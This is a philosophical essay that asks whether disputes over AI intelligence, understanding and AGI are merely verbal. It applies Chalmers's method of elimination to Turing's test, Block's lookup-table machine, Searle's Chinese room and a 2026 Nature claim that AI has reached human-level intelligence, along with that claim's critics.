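# Are disagreements over whether AI systems are intelligent merely verbal?

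## How to tell a verbal dispute from a real one

A dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. Arguments about artificial intelligence may be verbal, because people who agree on what an AI system can do often still argue about whether it is intelligent, whether it understands anything, or whether it counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the range of abilities a human has. Philosophers have long suspected that some of their own arguments are verbal, and in the past twenty years or so several have proposed tests for identifying such disputes.

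Suppose two engineers read the log of an AI agent that has just repaired a fault in a large program. The agent found the fault, changed four files and passed every test. One engineer says it obviously understands the code. The other thinks it understands nothing and is matching patterns. We can't tell from these remarks alone whether they disagree about how well the agent will handle a program unlike any it has encountered, or only about the word "understands".

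The standard example of a purely verbal dispute comes from William James's *Pragmatism* (1907), and the philosopher David Chalmers starts from it in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). A man walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. James said that whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, he does. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel's belly faces him the whole time. "Make the distinction, and there is no occasion for any farther dispute," James concluded, since everyone already knew where the man and the squirrel had been.

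### What makes a dispute verbal

Chalmers thinks the obvious definition of a verbal dispute is too narrow. On that definition, a dispute is verbal when the two speakers use the same sentence to state different things. One asserts *p*, the other denies *q*, and if they cleared up the misunderstanding, both would accept *p* and reject *q*. Chalmers calls such disputes narrowly verbal.

Suppose the people arguing about the squirrel both intend "go round" to mean whatever English speakers mean by it, and suppose English speakers mean just one thing. Then one party asserts exactly what the other denies, and one of them is wrong. But the argument is as silly as it was before. *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) discusses a more lifelike case from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. An American says that more than seven billion people live on earth. A German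 speaker, Guido, replies in English that there are far fewer than that. Guido has confused the English "billion", a thousand million, with the German *Billion*, a million million. What he said is false, but he has no unusual beliefs about the world's population, and a dictionary would settle the dispute.

So Chalmers prefers a wider notion. A dispute over a sentence is broadly verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. This is the notion to use for disputes about AI, because many people who say "AGI" could not define it and mean more or less whatever researchers mean by it.

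A dispute can be verbal even if neither side can define the disputed word. Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, insists that the whale is a fish, then lists the ways it differs from other fish, including its lungs and warm blood. He and the naturalist Linnaeus could agree about every organ in the animal. They differ because Ishmael uses "fish" for things that look and live like fish, while Linnaeus uses it for a biological group. Neither has to be able to say exactly which animals count. This matters for disputes about AI because few people who argue about intelligence could say precisely what they mean by it.

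Many disputes are partly verbal, arising from both a difference over a word and a difference over facts or values. Chalmers thinks this is true of arguments over nearly all the old philosophical questions of the form "What is X?" He also points out that agreement can be verbal. Two people who both say that AGI has arrived may mean different things by "AGI" and agree only on the wording.

Whether a dispute is verbal or factual depends on who is having it and what they already agree on, not just on the sentence in dispute. If two people agree that the man circled some animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse, their argument over "the man went round the squirrel" is factual. Chalmers makes the same point about free will. P.F. Strawson and his son Galen took opposite sides on it, and they may have disagreed about whether people are morally responsible for what they do in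 a world where every event has a prior cause. J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom also took opposite sides, but they may have agreed about responsibility and differed only over the phrase "free will". So there is no general answer to whether the question "Can machines think?" is merely verbal, because it depends on which people are disagreeing.

### Forbidding the word

How can anyone find out, if people are bad at saying what they mean? Chalmers's proposal is to stop asking them. His method of elimination goes like this:

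1. Forbid the contested word, along with any undisputed synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary which the parties still disagree about, where the disagreement is not itself verbal and is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is such a sentence, the original dispute was not wholly verbal. If there is none, it was (with one exception, which comes below).

What the parties still dispute at the end is the residual disagreement.

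Chalmers contrasts two disputes by forbidding the word at issue in each. In the murder trial of O.J. Simpson, people disagreed about whether Simpson was a murderer. Without the word "murderer", they would still have plenty to disagree about, such as whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. But if two astronomers agree about Pluto's size, shape and orbit and argue only about whether it is a planet, they would struggle to find anything to disagree about without the word "planet".

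The two sides might still find something to disagree about. One may think that terms in astronomy should be whatever is most useful to science, and the other that tradition deserves respect. Chalmers doesn't count this as part of the dispute about Pluto, because it bears on Pluto only through the word "planet", and settling it would settle only how to use that word. The rule matters a good deal for AI, where "We should keep the old meaning of AGI" can easily be mistaken for a claim about machines.

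The phrase "part of the original dispute" needs a definition, because otherwise any unrelated disagreement between the two parties would count. Chalmers offers a rough test. The new sentence is part of the old dispute if the parties, assuming they are reasonable, would both accept the old sentence once they agreed that the new one was true, and would both reject the old sentence once they agreed that the new one was false.

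If the engineers can't use the word "understands", the doubter might say that the system will fail when given the same fault in a programming language it has rarely met. The believer expects it to succeed. This looks like a residual disagreement, and an experiment could easily settle it. Before running the experiment, we can ask both engineers what each result would show. If the doubter would accept after a success that the system understands, and the believer would back down after a failure, the prediction was part of their dispute. If the doubter would still say that the system doesn't understand, that verdict did not rest on the prediction, and we have to repeat the process by asking what else is missing. If no result would change either engineer's verdict, their dispute is not about how the system will perform.

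For questions of the form "What is X?", Chalmers proposes a version of the method he calls the subscript gambit, which replaces the contested word with several numbered ones, each with a stated meaning. For example, one philosopher might hold that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and another that it is the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. They can call these freedom-1 and freedom-2, stop using "freedom" on its own, and see what they still disagree about. If one thinks that moral responsibility requires freedom-2 and the other doesn't, they have a real disagreement and a better statement of it. If they agree on all such claims, such as that freedom-1 brings a modest sort of responsibility and that freedom-2 would be good to have, then they were arguing about the word.

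We can do the same for AI. Let AGI-1 be a system that does most paid office work as well as the people now doing it. Let AGI-2 be a system that can learn any task a human can learn, from about as much practice. Someone who says "AGI is here" and means AGI-1 does not contradict someone who says "AGI is decades away" and means AGI-2. They may still disagree about whether AGI-1 soon leads to AGI-2, which is a much better question to argue about.

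Chalmers doesn't claim that the method is mechanical. It sometimes uncovers a real dispute that is only related to a verbal one, and step 2 requires us to already be able to recognise a non-verbal disagreement. People may also miss a residual disagreement because they didn't look hard enough, so failing to find one in five minutes of conversation is weak evidence that none exists.

### Words that nothing else can replace

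The exception is what Chalmers calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language's only descriptive word were "tall", speakers who were forbidden to use it couldn't state any disagreement about anyone's height. That would hardly show that their disagreements about height were verbal, since they would only have run out of words.

Chalmers thinks something similar happens in English with a few very basic concepts. A follower of Kant thinks an act is right if it has a certain relation to duty, and a consequentialist thinks it is right if it has good enough results. If they can't use the word "right", they will have the same argument about what people "ought" to do. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral word, they can no longer state their disagreement. Yet they might agree on every non-moral fact about the act and still disagree about whether to do it. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute,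 meaning a substantive dispute that nobody can restate in more basic terms. He gives consciousness as another example, since two people may agree about everything a mouse's brain and body do and still disagree about whether there is anything it is like to be a mouse.

The method would be useless if anyone could call a concept bedrock whenever they disliked the result, but Chalmers says that claim can rarely be made. People who agree on every fact about a vehicle that they can state without the word "car", but still disagree about whether it is a car, are arguing about a word. Nobody would believe them if they said that the concept of a car was bedrock. Chalmers's tentative list of bedrock concepts includes consciousness, certain kinds of "ought", existence, and some concepts of space and time, but not intelligence. He mentions that other philosophers would add intentional states (states that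 are about something, such as beliefs), which could put "understands" on the list.

By "it doesn't understand", the doubting engineer could also mean that the agent experiences nothing while it reads the code. In that case, forbidding the word "understand" quickly turns the dispute into one about consciousness, and being unable to restate that dispute in other words proves nothing. The engineer should then use the word "conscious" and drop the talk of pattern-matching, which is about how the agent works.

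Philosophers disagree about which concepts are bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once we know what a creature can discriminate, report and so on, any further question about its consciousness is empty. Chalmers argues against this view, but admits that no such argument has persuaded everybody. Cohnitz objects that the exemption is too lenient on philosophers, since their disputes are nearly always about fundamental notions. He uses an example from Chalmers's earlier work, in which humans look at two apples on a table and count two objects, while Martians count three because they count the pair as an object too. Each side might have its own primitive concept of existence, which the other can't acquire. They would then be talking past each other with no way of finding out. Cohnitz calls this a deep conceptual disagreement, and reserves "merely verbal" for shallow disagreements, which end once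 somebody draws a distinction that both sides can grasp.

The method of elimination can show that an argument about an AI system comes down to consciousness, but it can't show whether the remaining disagreement is substantive or empty.

### When a verbal dispute still matters

A dispute can be wholly about a word and still be worth having. In a Monty Python sketch that Chalmers cites, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting mere contradiction. Whether he is getting what he paid for depends on what counts as an "argument", which is a verbal question if anything is.

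Kocurek points out in *Verbal Disagreement and Semantic Plans* that New York taxes sandwiches at nearly 9 per cent, and that the state's tax bulletin lists burritos as sandwiches. Two people can agree about what is in a burrito and still have money at stake in whether it counts as a "sandwich". The word is here a triggering term, meaning a word in a contract, policy or law whose application creates, changes or ends a duty or a right. "AGI" has also been a triggering term, in a contract between two of the largest companies in AI.

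The choice of a word can also matter because the word praises or blames, even when no law depends on it. In the 2010 World Cup, the Uruguayan footballer Luis Suárez handled the ball to stop a last-minute goal by Ghana. Almotahari (2019) recalls students and faculty arguing about whether Suárez had "cheated", and some of them felt even then that the argument was merely verbal. They all knew what he had done, but "cheat" is an accusation, and withholding it spares him some blame. Chalmers notes that philosophers can distinguish several senses of "torture" or "terrorism", but it still matters greatly which acts the public applies these words to. "Intelligent" is a term of praise and "mere pattern-matching" is dismissive, so the choice between them can matter in the same way.

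A merely verbal dispute is a verbal dispute in which nothing important depends on how the word is used. The squirrel dispute is merely verbal in this sense, but the burrito dispute isn't, at least in New York. Not all writers use the phrase this way. Kocurek reserves "merely verbal" for disputes in which people misunderstand each other, as when one means a bank that holds money and the other means a riverbank, and uses "wholly verbal" for disputes about language in which the speakers may understand each other perfectly. Chalmers's question, "what turns on this?", is more useful when the word may appear in a statute.

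People who know that they use a word differently, and keep arguing anyway, often disagree about how it should be used. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) define a metalinguistic negotiation as a dispute in which speakers use a term in conflicting ways to press views about how people should use it. Their favourite example, from Peter Ludlow, is an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belongs on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One speaker thinks that a horse can be an athlete, and the other doesn't. They agree on how fast Secretariat ran but disagree about what "athlete" ought to cover, possibly because they care about how people treat horses, or about what sort of excellence deserves honour.

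Speakers can be arguing about a word without knowing it. Plunkett and Sundell expect some to deny it strongly, and think the diagnosis may still be right. That is convenient for the theory, but it is also a reason to apply it cautiously, because anybody can accuse an opponent of "really" arguing about a word. If the opponent can name an experiment that would settle the matter, the accusation is wrong or at least incomplete.

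Kocurek adds that deciding how to use a word is different from believing that everyone should use it that way. Someone may agree that astronomers were right to redefine "planet" but still call Pluto a planet out of nostalgia. That person's dispute with astronomers is verbal, because they aren't negotiating how the word should be used.

Conceptual engineering is the same activity done deliberately. It means assessing what a word means and changing that meaning to serve a stated purpose better. Chalmers describes the work of Sally Haslanger, who asks what practical purposes the words "race" and "gender" serve and argues that they ought to have the meanings that serve those purposes best. The International Astronomical Union changed the meaning of "planet" in 2006, when it excluded Pluto by requiring that a planet have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. It did so because astronomers expected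 to find dozens more objects like Pluto and didn't want dozens more planets. Many people were upset, and some still resist the change. The union had the standing to decide, but nobody has that standing for most words. Herman Cappelen, another philosopher of language, has also argued that speakers do not control even what they themselves mean, which makes conceptual engineering harder than it looks.

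### Rival accounts

The weak spot in Chalmers's definition is the phrase "disagree about the meaning". Cohnitz points out that young children use words competently before they have any beliefs about meaning. Guido's case raises another problem. If the meaning of his English word "billion" depends on other English speakers, the content of his thoughts may too, and then he correctly believes that "billion" means billion. Cohnitz looks instead at how each speaker is disposed to apply the term across a range of imagined situations, whatever the speaker believes about the word. The dispute is merely verbal if those dispositions differ and pointing this out would end the dispute between rational people.

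Hirsch (2005), in *Physical-Object Ontology, Verbal Disputes, and Common Sense*, tests for verbal disputes by interpreting each side's language rather than examining what speakers have in mind. An acquaintance of his maintained that a drinking glass is a kind of cup. If a whole community talked as she does, it would be sensible to interpret their word "cup" as covering glasses, which would make what they say true in their language. A community that talked as Hirsch does would likewise speak truly in its own language when it denied this. When both sides can be interpreted as speaking truly in this way, the dispute is verbal. Hirsch relies here on the principle of charity, the rule that, other things being equal, an interpreter should prefer readings on which people's shared assertions are true or at least reasonable.

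Hirsch is careful not to let his account make every dispute verbal. Someone he knows claims that a ball thrown into the air comes down much faster than it went up. One could invent a language in which that is true, but he would take the claim back after a few experiments, so the charitable reading is that he is wrong about balls. Hirsch thinks most disputes outside philosophy are like this, and that for almost any of them, such as a dispute over extraterrestrial life, one would have no idea how to interpret both sides as right. This is perhaps the most useful part of his account for AI, because it implies that a person who would withdraw "it can't reason" after seeing certain results was making a claim about the system.

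Other philosophers focus on what speakers intend to convey. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, reports that Vermeulen takes this "speaker's meaning" as basic, and Knoll does the same. On Knoll's account, speakers in a merely verbal dispute have no relevant disagreement about their subject but use a key expression to convey different things. Kocurek builds on the same idea with what he calls semantic plans, which are intentions about how to interpret words. On his account, roughly, two people disagree verbally over a sentence if the disagreement would disappear as soon as either adopted the other's interpretation.

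All of these accounts agree on the squirrel, but they differ on people who defer to an authority. Suppose that two speakers both plan to use "planet" however the astronomers' union uses it, but disagree about what the union decided. Kocurek offers two versions of his theory, one that makes their dispute about Pluto verbal and one that makes it factual, and sees no need to choose between them. The same kind of dispute could arise over "AGI" and a company's official definition. It seems enough to say that the two people disagree about the contents of a document.

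*Modeling Metadisputes*, by Kocurek, argues that disputes about whether another dispute is verbal may themselves be verbal. An outsider knows only which sentences each party accepts. Often these can be explained equally well by supposing that the parties share a meaning but hold different beliefs, or that they share beliefs but mean different things. There may be no further fact that favours either explanation. Kocurek takes this possibility seriously but does not claim to have proved it. Even so, it suggests caution in judging whether a dispute between public figures is verbal when they have never sat down together and answered the same questions.

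### Could there be a hidden answer?

Two people who agree on everything they know about an AI system could still be disagreeing about a fact if "intelligence" is like "gold". People used the word "gold" for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, but a lump of pyrite that fooled every expert was still not gold, because the word referred to a real kind of substance, whatever its users believed. It is similarly natural to think that Ishmael was simply wrong when he called the whale a fish in *Moby-Dick*. If "intelligence" also refers to a real kind of thing, then whether a system is intelligent has an answer that may be hidden from everyone in the argument.

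Theodore Sider generalizes this thought, and Knoll explains his view with the question of whether the pope is a bachelor. "Bachelor" could mean an unmarried adult man, or one who is eligible to marry. Both meanings fit how people use the word, and neither matches a deeper division in nature than the other. The pope is a bachelor only on the first meaning, so for Sider the question lacks substance. Immanuel Kant was a bachelor on both meanings, so the question about him avoids this problem. Other words may have one candidate meaning that matches the structure of the world better than the others, and on Sider's theory that structure helps determine what the word means. Someone who believes in real intelligence can hope that "intelligence" is one of these words.

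Chalmers replies with a case in which the parties have distinguished intelligence-1 from intelligence-2 and know which systems have each, what each explains, and how valuable each is. One of them still wants to know which is *really* intelligence. There may well be a correct answer, but the person who learns it learns only what a word refers to. Chalmers compares two ways in which an idle question could come to matter. If somebody offers a prize for the right answer about the man and the squirrel, people who know how both of them moved can settle who gets it by studying how English speakers use "go round". If the path of an asteroid heading for earth depends on the exact position of one particle, studying English won't help. The question about real intelligence, he would say, is like the one with the prize. Caring about it for its own sake, once everything else is known, seems to him a kind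 of fetishism. Theorists who say they care about what X really is, and not about the concept of X, would do better to say what they want X to explain and show that their candidate explains it.

This is a good reply to somebody who already has all the other facts, but nobody arguing about AI has them. It is an open question about the world whether one underlying capacity makes a system good at proofs, at contract law and at finding its way round an unfamiliar building, so that strength in two of these predicts strength in the third, or whether these are separate skills that happen to go together in people. "But is it *really* intelligence?" is often a clumsy way of asking that question. The method of elimination can reveal the question but can't answer it, and as long as it is open, a dispute that depends on it isn't verbal. So the real-kind objection gives no reason to abandon the test, but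 it does give a strong reason not to declare too early that the parties agree on the facts.

Sider's followers, too, can still claim, without using the bare word "intelligence", that intelligence-1 matches a real division among minds and intelligence-2 doesn't, and others can dispute that claim in the same terms.

Even if intelligence were a real kind with a sharp natural boundary, the two engineers might still have been discussing different things. Knoll shows that whether a word picks out a real kind is logically independent of whether a dispute using that word is verbal. Number words are among the most precise we have, but people can still talk past each other with "billion". And two people can have a real disagreement using an imprecise word like "bachelor", if they disagree about whether the pope is one because one of them thinks he has a wife.

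The part of Chalmers's account most open to challenge is the judgement that nothing important remains. That judgement depends on values, and he says he can't hope to settle whether they are objective. This hardly matters in cases about contracts and laws, because what is important is written down. In public arguments, somebody has to decide what is worth caring about, and the best safeguard is to name what would be at stake.

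### Four questions for the cases

1. **What do the parties say without the word?** Where they have published enough, they have often done the elimination themselves: a sceptic who denies that a model "understands" usually goes on to say what it can't do. Those sentences deserve more attention than the headline. If all that remains is consciousness, or a bare "ought", the parties may have reached bedrock, and silence at that point doesn't make the dispute verbal.

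2. **Do they still differ about what systems do or will do?** This covers predictions, explanations of how a system gets its results, and claims about which abilities go together. A difference counts as part of the dispute if settling it would change at least somebody's verdict, and most clearly if it would change everybody's. The people best placed to tell are those who said in advance what they would accept.

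3. **Do they differ about how systems should be treated?** People who expect exactly the same behaviour from a system may disagree about whether to trust it with patients, release it to the public or give it any moral consideration. That is a disagreement about values, and it survives the loss of the word only if they would still have it after agreeing to say "AGI-1". Someone who wants a system restricted solely because a policy restricts "AGI" has a reason that belongs under the next question.

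4. **Does any rule attach to the word?** If a contract, a safety policy or a statute uses it, a dispute can be purely verbal and cost somebody a great deal of money. One then needs to know who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it, and what happens when they do.

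## Is behaving intelligently enough to be intelligent? From Turing to a 2026 claim in Nature

The first case is Turing's (1950) *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which tried to avoid the contested word. The paper opened with the question "Can machines think?" but dropped it within a paragraph. Turing argued that if "machine" and "think" were defined by their normal use, the answer would come from a survey like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. A survey can find out what English speakers call thinking, but it can't find out what a computer will do.

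Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then gave the man's part to a computer and asked how well it could play. In the usual modern version, the Turing test, a judge types to a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is the person. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes a 1952 BBC broadcast in which Turing said that asking whether a machine could pass wasn't the same as asking whether machines think, but was "near enough for our present purposes". Turing meant a pass to be enough to credit a machine with thinking, but he allowed that a machine that failed might still think.

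Turing predicted that by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking out the computer after five minutes of questioning. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he also predicted that by then people would "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

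Machines took longer to pass for human than Turing predicted. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Turing's sample questions included a request for a sonnet, and Brown University's *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026) points out that ChatGPT now writes one on demand, then asks whether that makes it intelligent. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, notes that a Merriam-Webster dictionary of 1958 included "unintelligent" in one of its definitions of a machine, so anyone who denied then that machines could think might simply have been relying on that definition. Few people now regard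 "thinking machine" as a contradiction in terms, but anyone who uses the phrase should still expect disagreement.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra put the view that the question is verbal plainly in 1984, when he remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. The linguist Noam Chomsky has often used the comparison to argue that such questions call for a decision about how to use words and have no factual answer. He wrote that fooling people into taking a submarine for a whale wouldn't show whether submarines really swim. English speakers happen to say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, while the Russian verb *plavat'* covers both swimmers and ships, and marine engineers can ignore the difference.

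But the comparison works only because everyone already knows how a submarine moves. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and nobody knows in comparable detail how they arrive at their answers. Calling something intelligent also raises more expectations than saying it swims. If we call a new colleague intelligent, we expect them to cope with next month's problem as well as this month's. Chomsky himself has made claims about LLMs that, right or wrong, don't depend on how we use the word "think". In a 2023 *New York Times* essay, he and two co-authors said that languages no human could learn are no harder for these systems to learn than human languages.

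Turing's replacement of one question with another looks a lot like Chalmers's method of elimination, but Turing didn't check that answering the new question would change people's answers to the old one. For many sceptics it wouldn't, and two thought experiments explain why.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block began by repairing the Turing test. By "intelligent" he meant having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else. If being intelligent is just passing the test, the judge can't be wrong, but judges are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting keywords. If a user mentioned a father, the program replied with a stock question about fathers. It was so convincing that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

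So Block improved the definition by removing the judge. Under the new definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that would meet even this definition but, he thought, would have no intelligence.

Suppose that programmers have written down every possible conversation of a fixed length, say an hour, in which one party always replies sensibly. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the hour, only searching the stored conversations and copying sentences from them.

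We can estimate how big the list would have to be. Take a keyboard with 50 symbols and a conversation of 2,000 characters, which is about a page of text. There are 50 possibilities for the first character, 50 × 50 for the first two, and 50^2000 for the whole page. The logarithm of 50 is about 1.699, so that is about 10^3398 possible conversations. By comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Most of those conversations are gibberish, but the list can leave out only the machine's gibberish, because the judge may type gibberish and the machine needs a sensible reply to that too. If the judge types half the characters, and the machine stores only one reply to each thing the judge might type, it still needs about 10^1699 entries.

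This didn't trouble Block, because he was attacking a definition. He concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to its programmers, so a definition that counts it as intelligent is wrong. Block's own view, which he called psychologism, was that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He denied that this was prejudice in favour of human brains. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and turned out to think by quite different methods, he thought it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He objected only to certain mechanisms, such as looking everything up.

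McDermott replies that the table might not be so stupid. Suppose somebody writes a program that really does model a human mind. Programmers often speed up a program by storing results in advance instead of calculating them each time. An automatic process could, in principle, repeat this until only a table was left, without anybody thinking up the replies. If the original program had thoughts, McDermott asks, why deny them to an optimised version that gives the same answers? One objection is that the table does nothing but search when asked a question, so any thinking probably took place while the entries were being computed. But McDermott has at least shown that we can't infer how the table came to be so good from the fact that it is only a table.

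Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attacks Block's argument at a different point. He holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, think that Block refutes a definition Turing never gave. On their reading, Turing claimed only that in the actual world, where nobody can build such a table, a machine that did well at the game would be thinking.

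If we forbid the word "intelligent", Block and his behaviourist opponent have little left to disagree about, because they agree on what the machine would print and how it would find it. But the example does show that the word "intelligent", as most people use it, doesn't refer to behaviour alone, since even McDermott, who rejects the argument, admits that almost everyone who hears it agrees with Block.

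The size of the table also matters because no physical system can store an answer to everything. A real system that answers questions nobody has asked before must therefore work out its answers, and how it does so affects which questions it will get wrong. So a dispute about the inner processes of an existing system is usually also a dispute about its future behaviour.

### The Chinese room

John Searle had published a more sweeping argument a year earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back other shapes, and the rules are so good that the answers read like a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, but he doesn't understand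 a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding, because a program works on the shapes of symbols (their syntax), and this doesn't supply their meaning (semantics).

Block objected to one stupid mechanism but was willing to accept others. Searle's argument, if it works, rules out every machine that relies solely on running a program, however the program is organised.

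The most popular reply is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and boxes, understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain a second system, which understands Chinese but can't tell him so in English. This sounds bizarre, but a man who had memorised a program that can hold a conversation would be bizarre too, and it isn't obvious that our intuitions about him are reliable.

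Other critics argued that the symbols might acquire meanings if the computer were put in a robot with cameras and arms, so that hamburgers caused it to produce the symbol for "hamburger". Searle replied that the camera would only send in more symbols, and that anyone who proposes this concedes that symbols alone aren't enough. A third group imagined a program that simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. In response, Searle imagined water pipes in place of the nerve cells, with the man opening and closing the valves, and said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. The obvious objection is that no single nerve cell understands Chinese either, even though the speaker does.

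Finally, some asked how Searle knew that other *people* understood anything, if behaviour wasn't enough. He replied that this was a question about evidence, whereas he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand.

That reply shows that experiments could do little to settle the dispute. Searle grants that the room answers every question perfectly, so nobody can refute him by producing a machine that gives better answers. He says that the symbols mean nothing *to* the man. His opponents say that meaning is a matter of how a system uses symbols and what causes it to produce them. If Searle's point is that nothing in the room experiences understanding, the dispute is about consciousness, which Chalmers tentatively counts as bedrock. If the dispute is about meaning without experience, then meaning would have to be bedrock too, which is more controversial.

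### The claim that it has already happened

On 2 February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment by four researchers at UC San Diego: the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes and state in the subtitle that the evidence is clear.

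They began from what they called a common informal definition, that a generally intelligent system "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Such a system needs breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. They admitted that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and relied on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. They added that a generally intelligent system needn't be perfect or cover every subject, since no individual person meets those demands, and that it needn't work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

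Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence. We infer that other people understand from what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. The four wanted the same standard for machines. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the evidence as three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation at the level of the Turing test. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman and includes revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. They said the best LLMs had already reached the first two tiers.

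Much of the Comment answers objections. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, collects several of these answers and the reactions to them.

Critics say that intelligence needs a body. The four replied that people would credit intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his. LLMs also don't set their own goals, and even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. The four conceded this but said it doesn't matter, because an Oracle of Delphi that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. Finally, children learn a concept from a few examples, whereas LLMs need vast amounts of text. The four answered that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who needed one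 year.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because how good a system is now and how fast it can learn something new are different abilities. The two masters are equally good at chess, but if both had to learn a new game by Friday, most of us would bet on the one who learned chess quickly. A critic who cares about learning can reasonably ask about that difference, and the example doesn't answer the question. Similarly, the Oracle example shows that people would apply the word "intelligent" to a passive system, but not that such a system could acquire all the abilities of one that acts and sees what happens.

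### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the definition. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that it seemed to shift. The Comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then calls it biased towards humans to require bodily skills. If controlling one's limbs is among the cognitive tasks that humans perform, a disembodied alien may be intelligent but lacks *general* intelligence as the four defined it. They could reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" leaves room for a few exceptions. Both replies concern how to define general intelligence, and nobody in the exchange thinks that chatbots have these bodily skills.

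Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects that the definition is circular, since "cognitive" tasks are just those that need intelligence. He also objects that it is so broad that a mere imitation of intelligence would satisfy it. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove he hasn't dug up pyrite. For Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He sees skill at mathematics and science as a result of intelligence rather than what it consists in.

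In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their *Nature* letter, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse the four of lowering the standard for AGI. They say "AGI" originally meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that recent writers have diluted it to good scores on standard tests. They also complain that systems with good scores often do badly when conditions change a little. This second complaint, which can be stated without using "AGI", matters more here than who is right about the term's history.

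Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, revived the lookup-table objection. In principle, a big enough table could do anything that a person can do through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, so the definition fails. Maudlin's better argument is that when we infer intelligence from behaviour, we should use everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A glance is usually enough for a shopper to recognise real fruit, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing fakes and that some may be in the shop. We credit other people with intelligence because we have good reason to think that they produce their answers in much the way we do. We know that an LLM has a very different origin, and Maudlin thinks that taking this into account is sound reasoning, not bias.

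This is an objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, and the four can accept part of it without giving up their claim. If behaviour is only *evidence* of intelligence, they needn't call the table intelligent, because once we know how the table works we have a better explanation of its answers. But then they can't also define intelligence as the ability to do the tasks, and the Comment seems to do both. They need to say what the behaviour is evidence for.

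In *AI and the human mind*, a letter published in *Nature* in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) goes further than Maudlin. He argues that human minds are black boxes but LLMs are not, because engineers designed LLMs and know that they work by predicting text. In his view, that mechanism already explains what the models do, so there is no need to attribute understanding to them. To establish that a machine has general intelligence, he thinks, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, an essay in Italian, he adds that our ignorance about human thought is no reason to conclude that we don't know how our own machines work.

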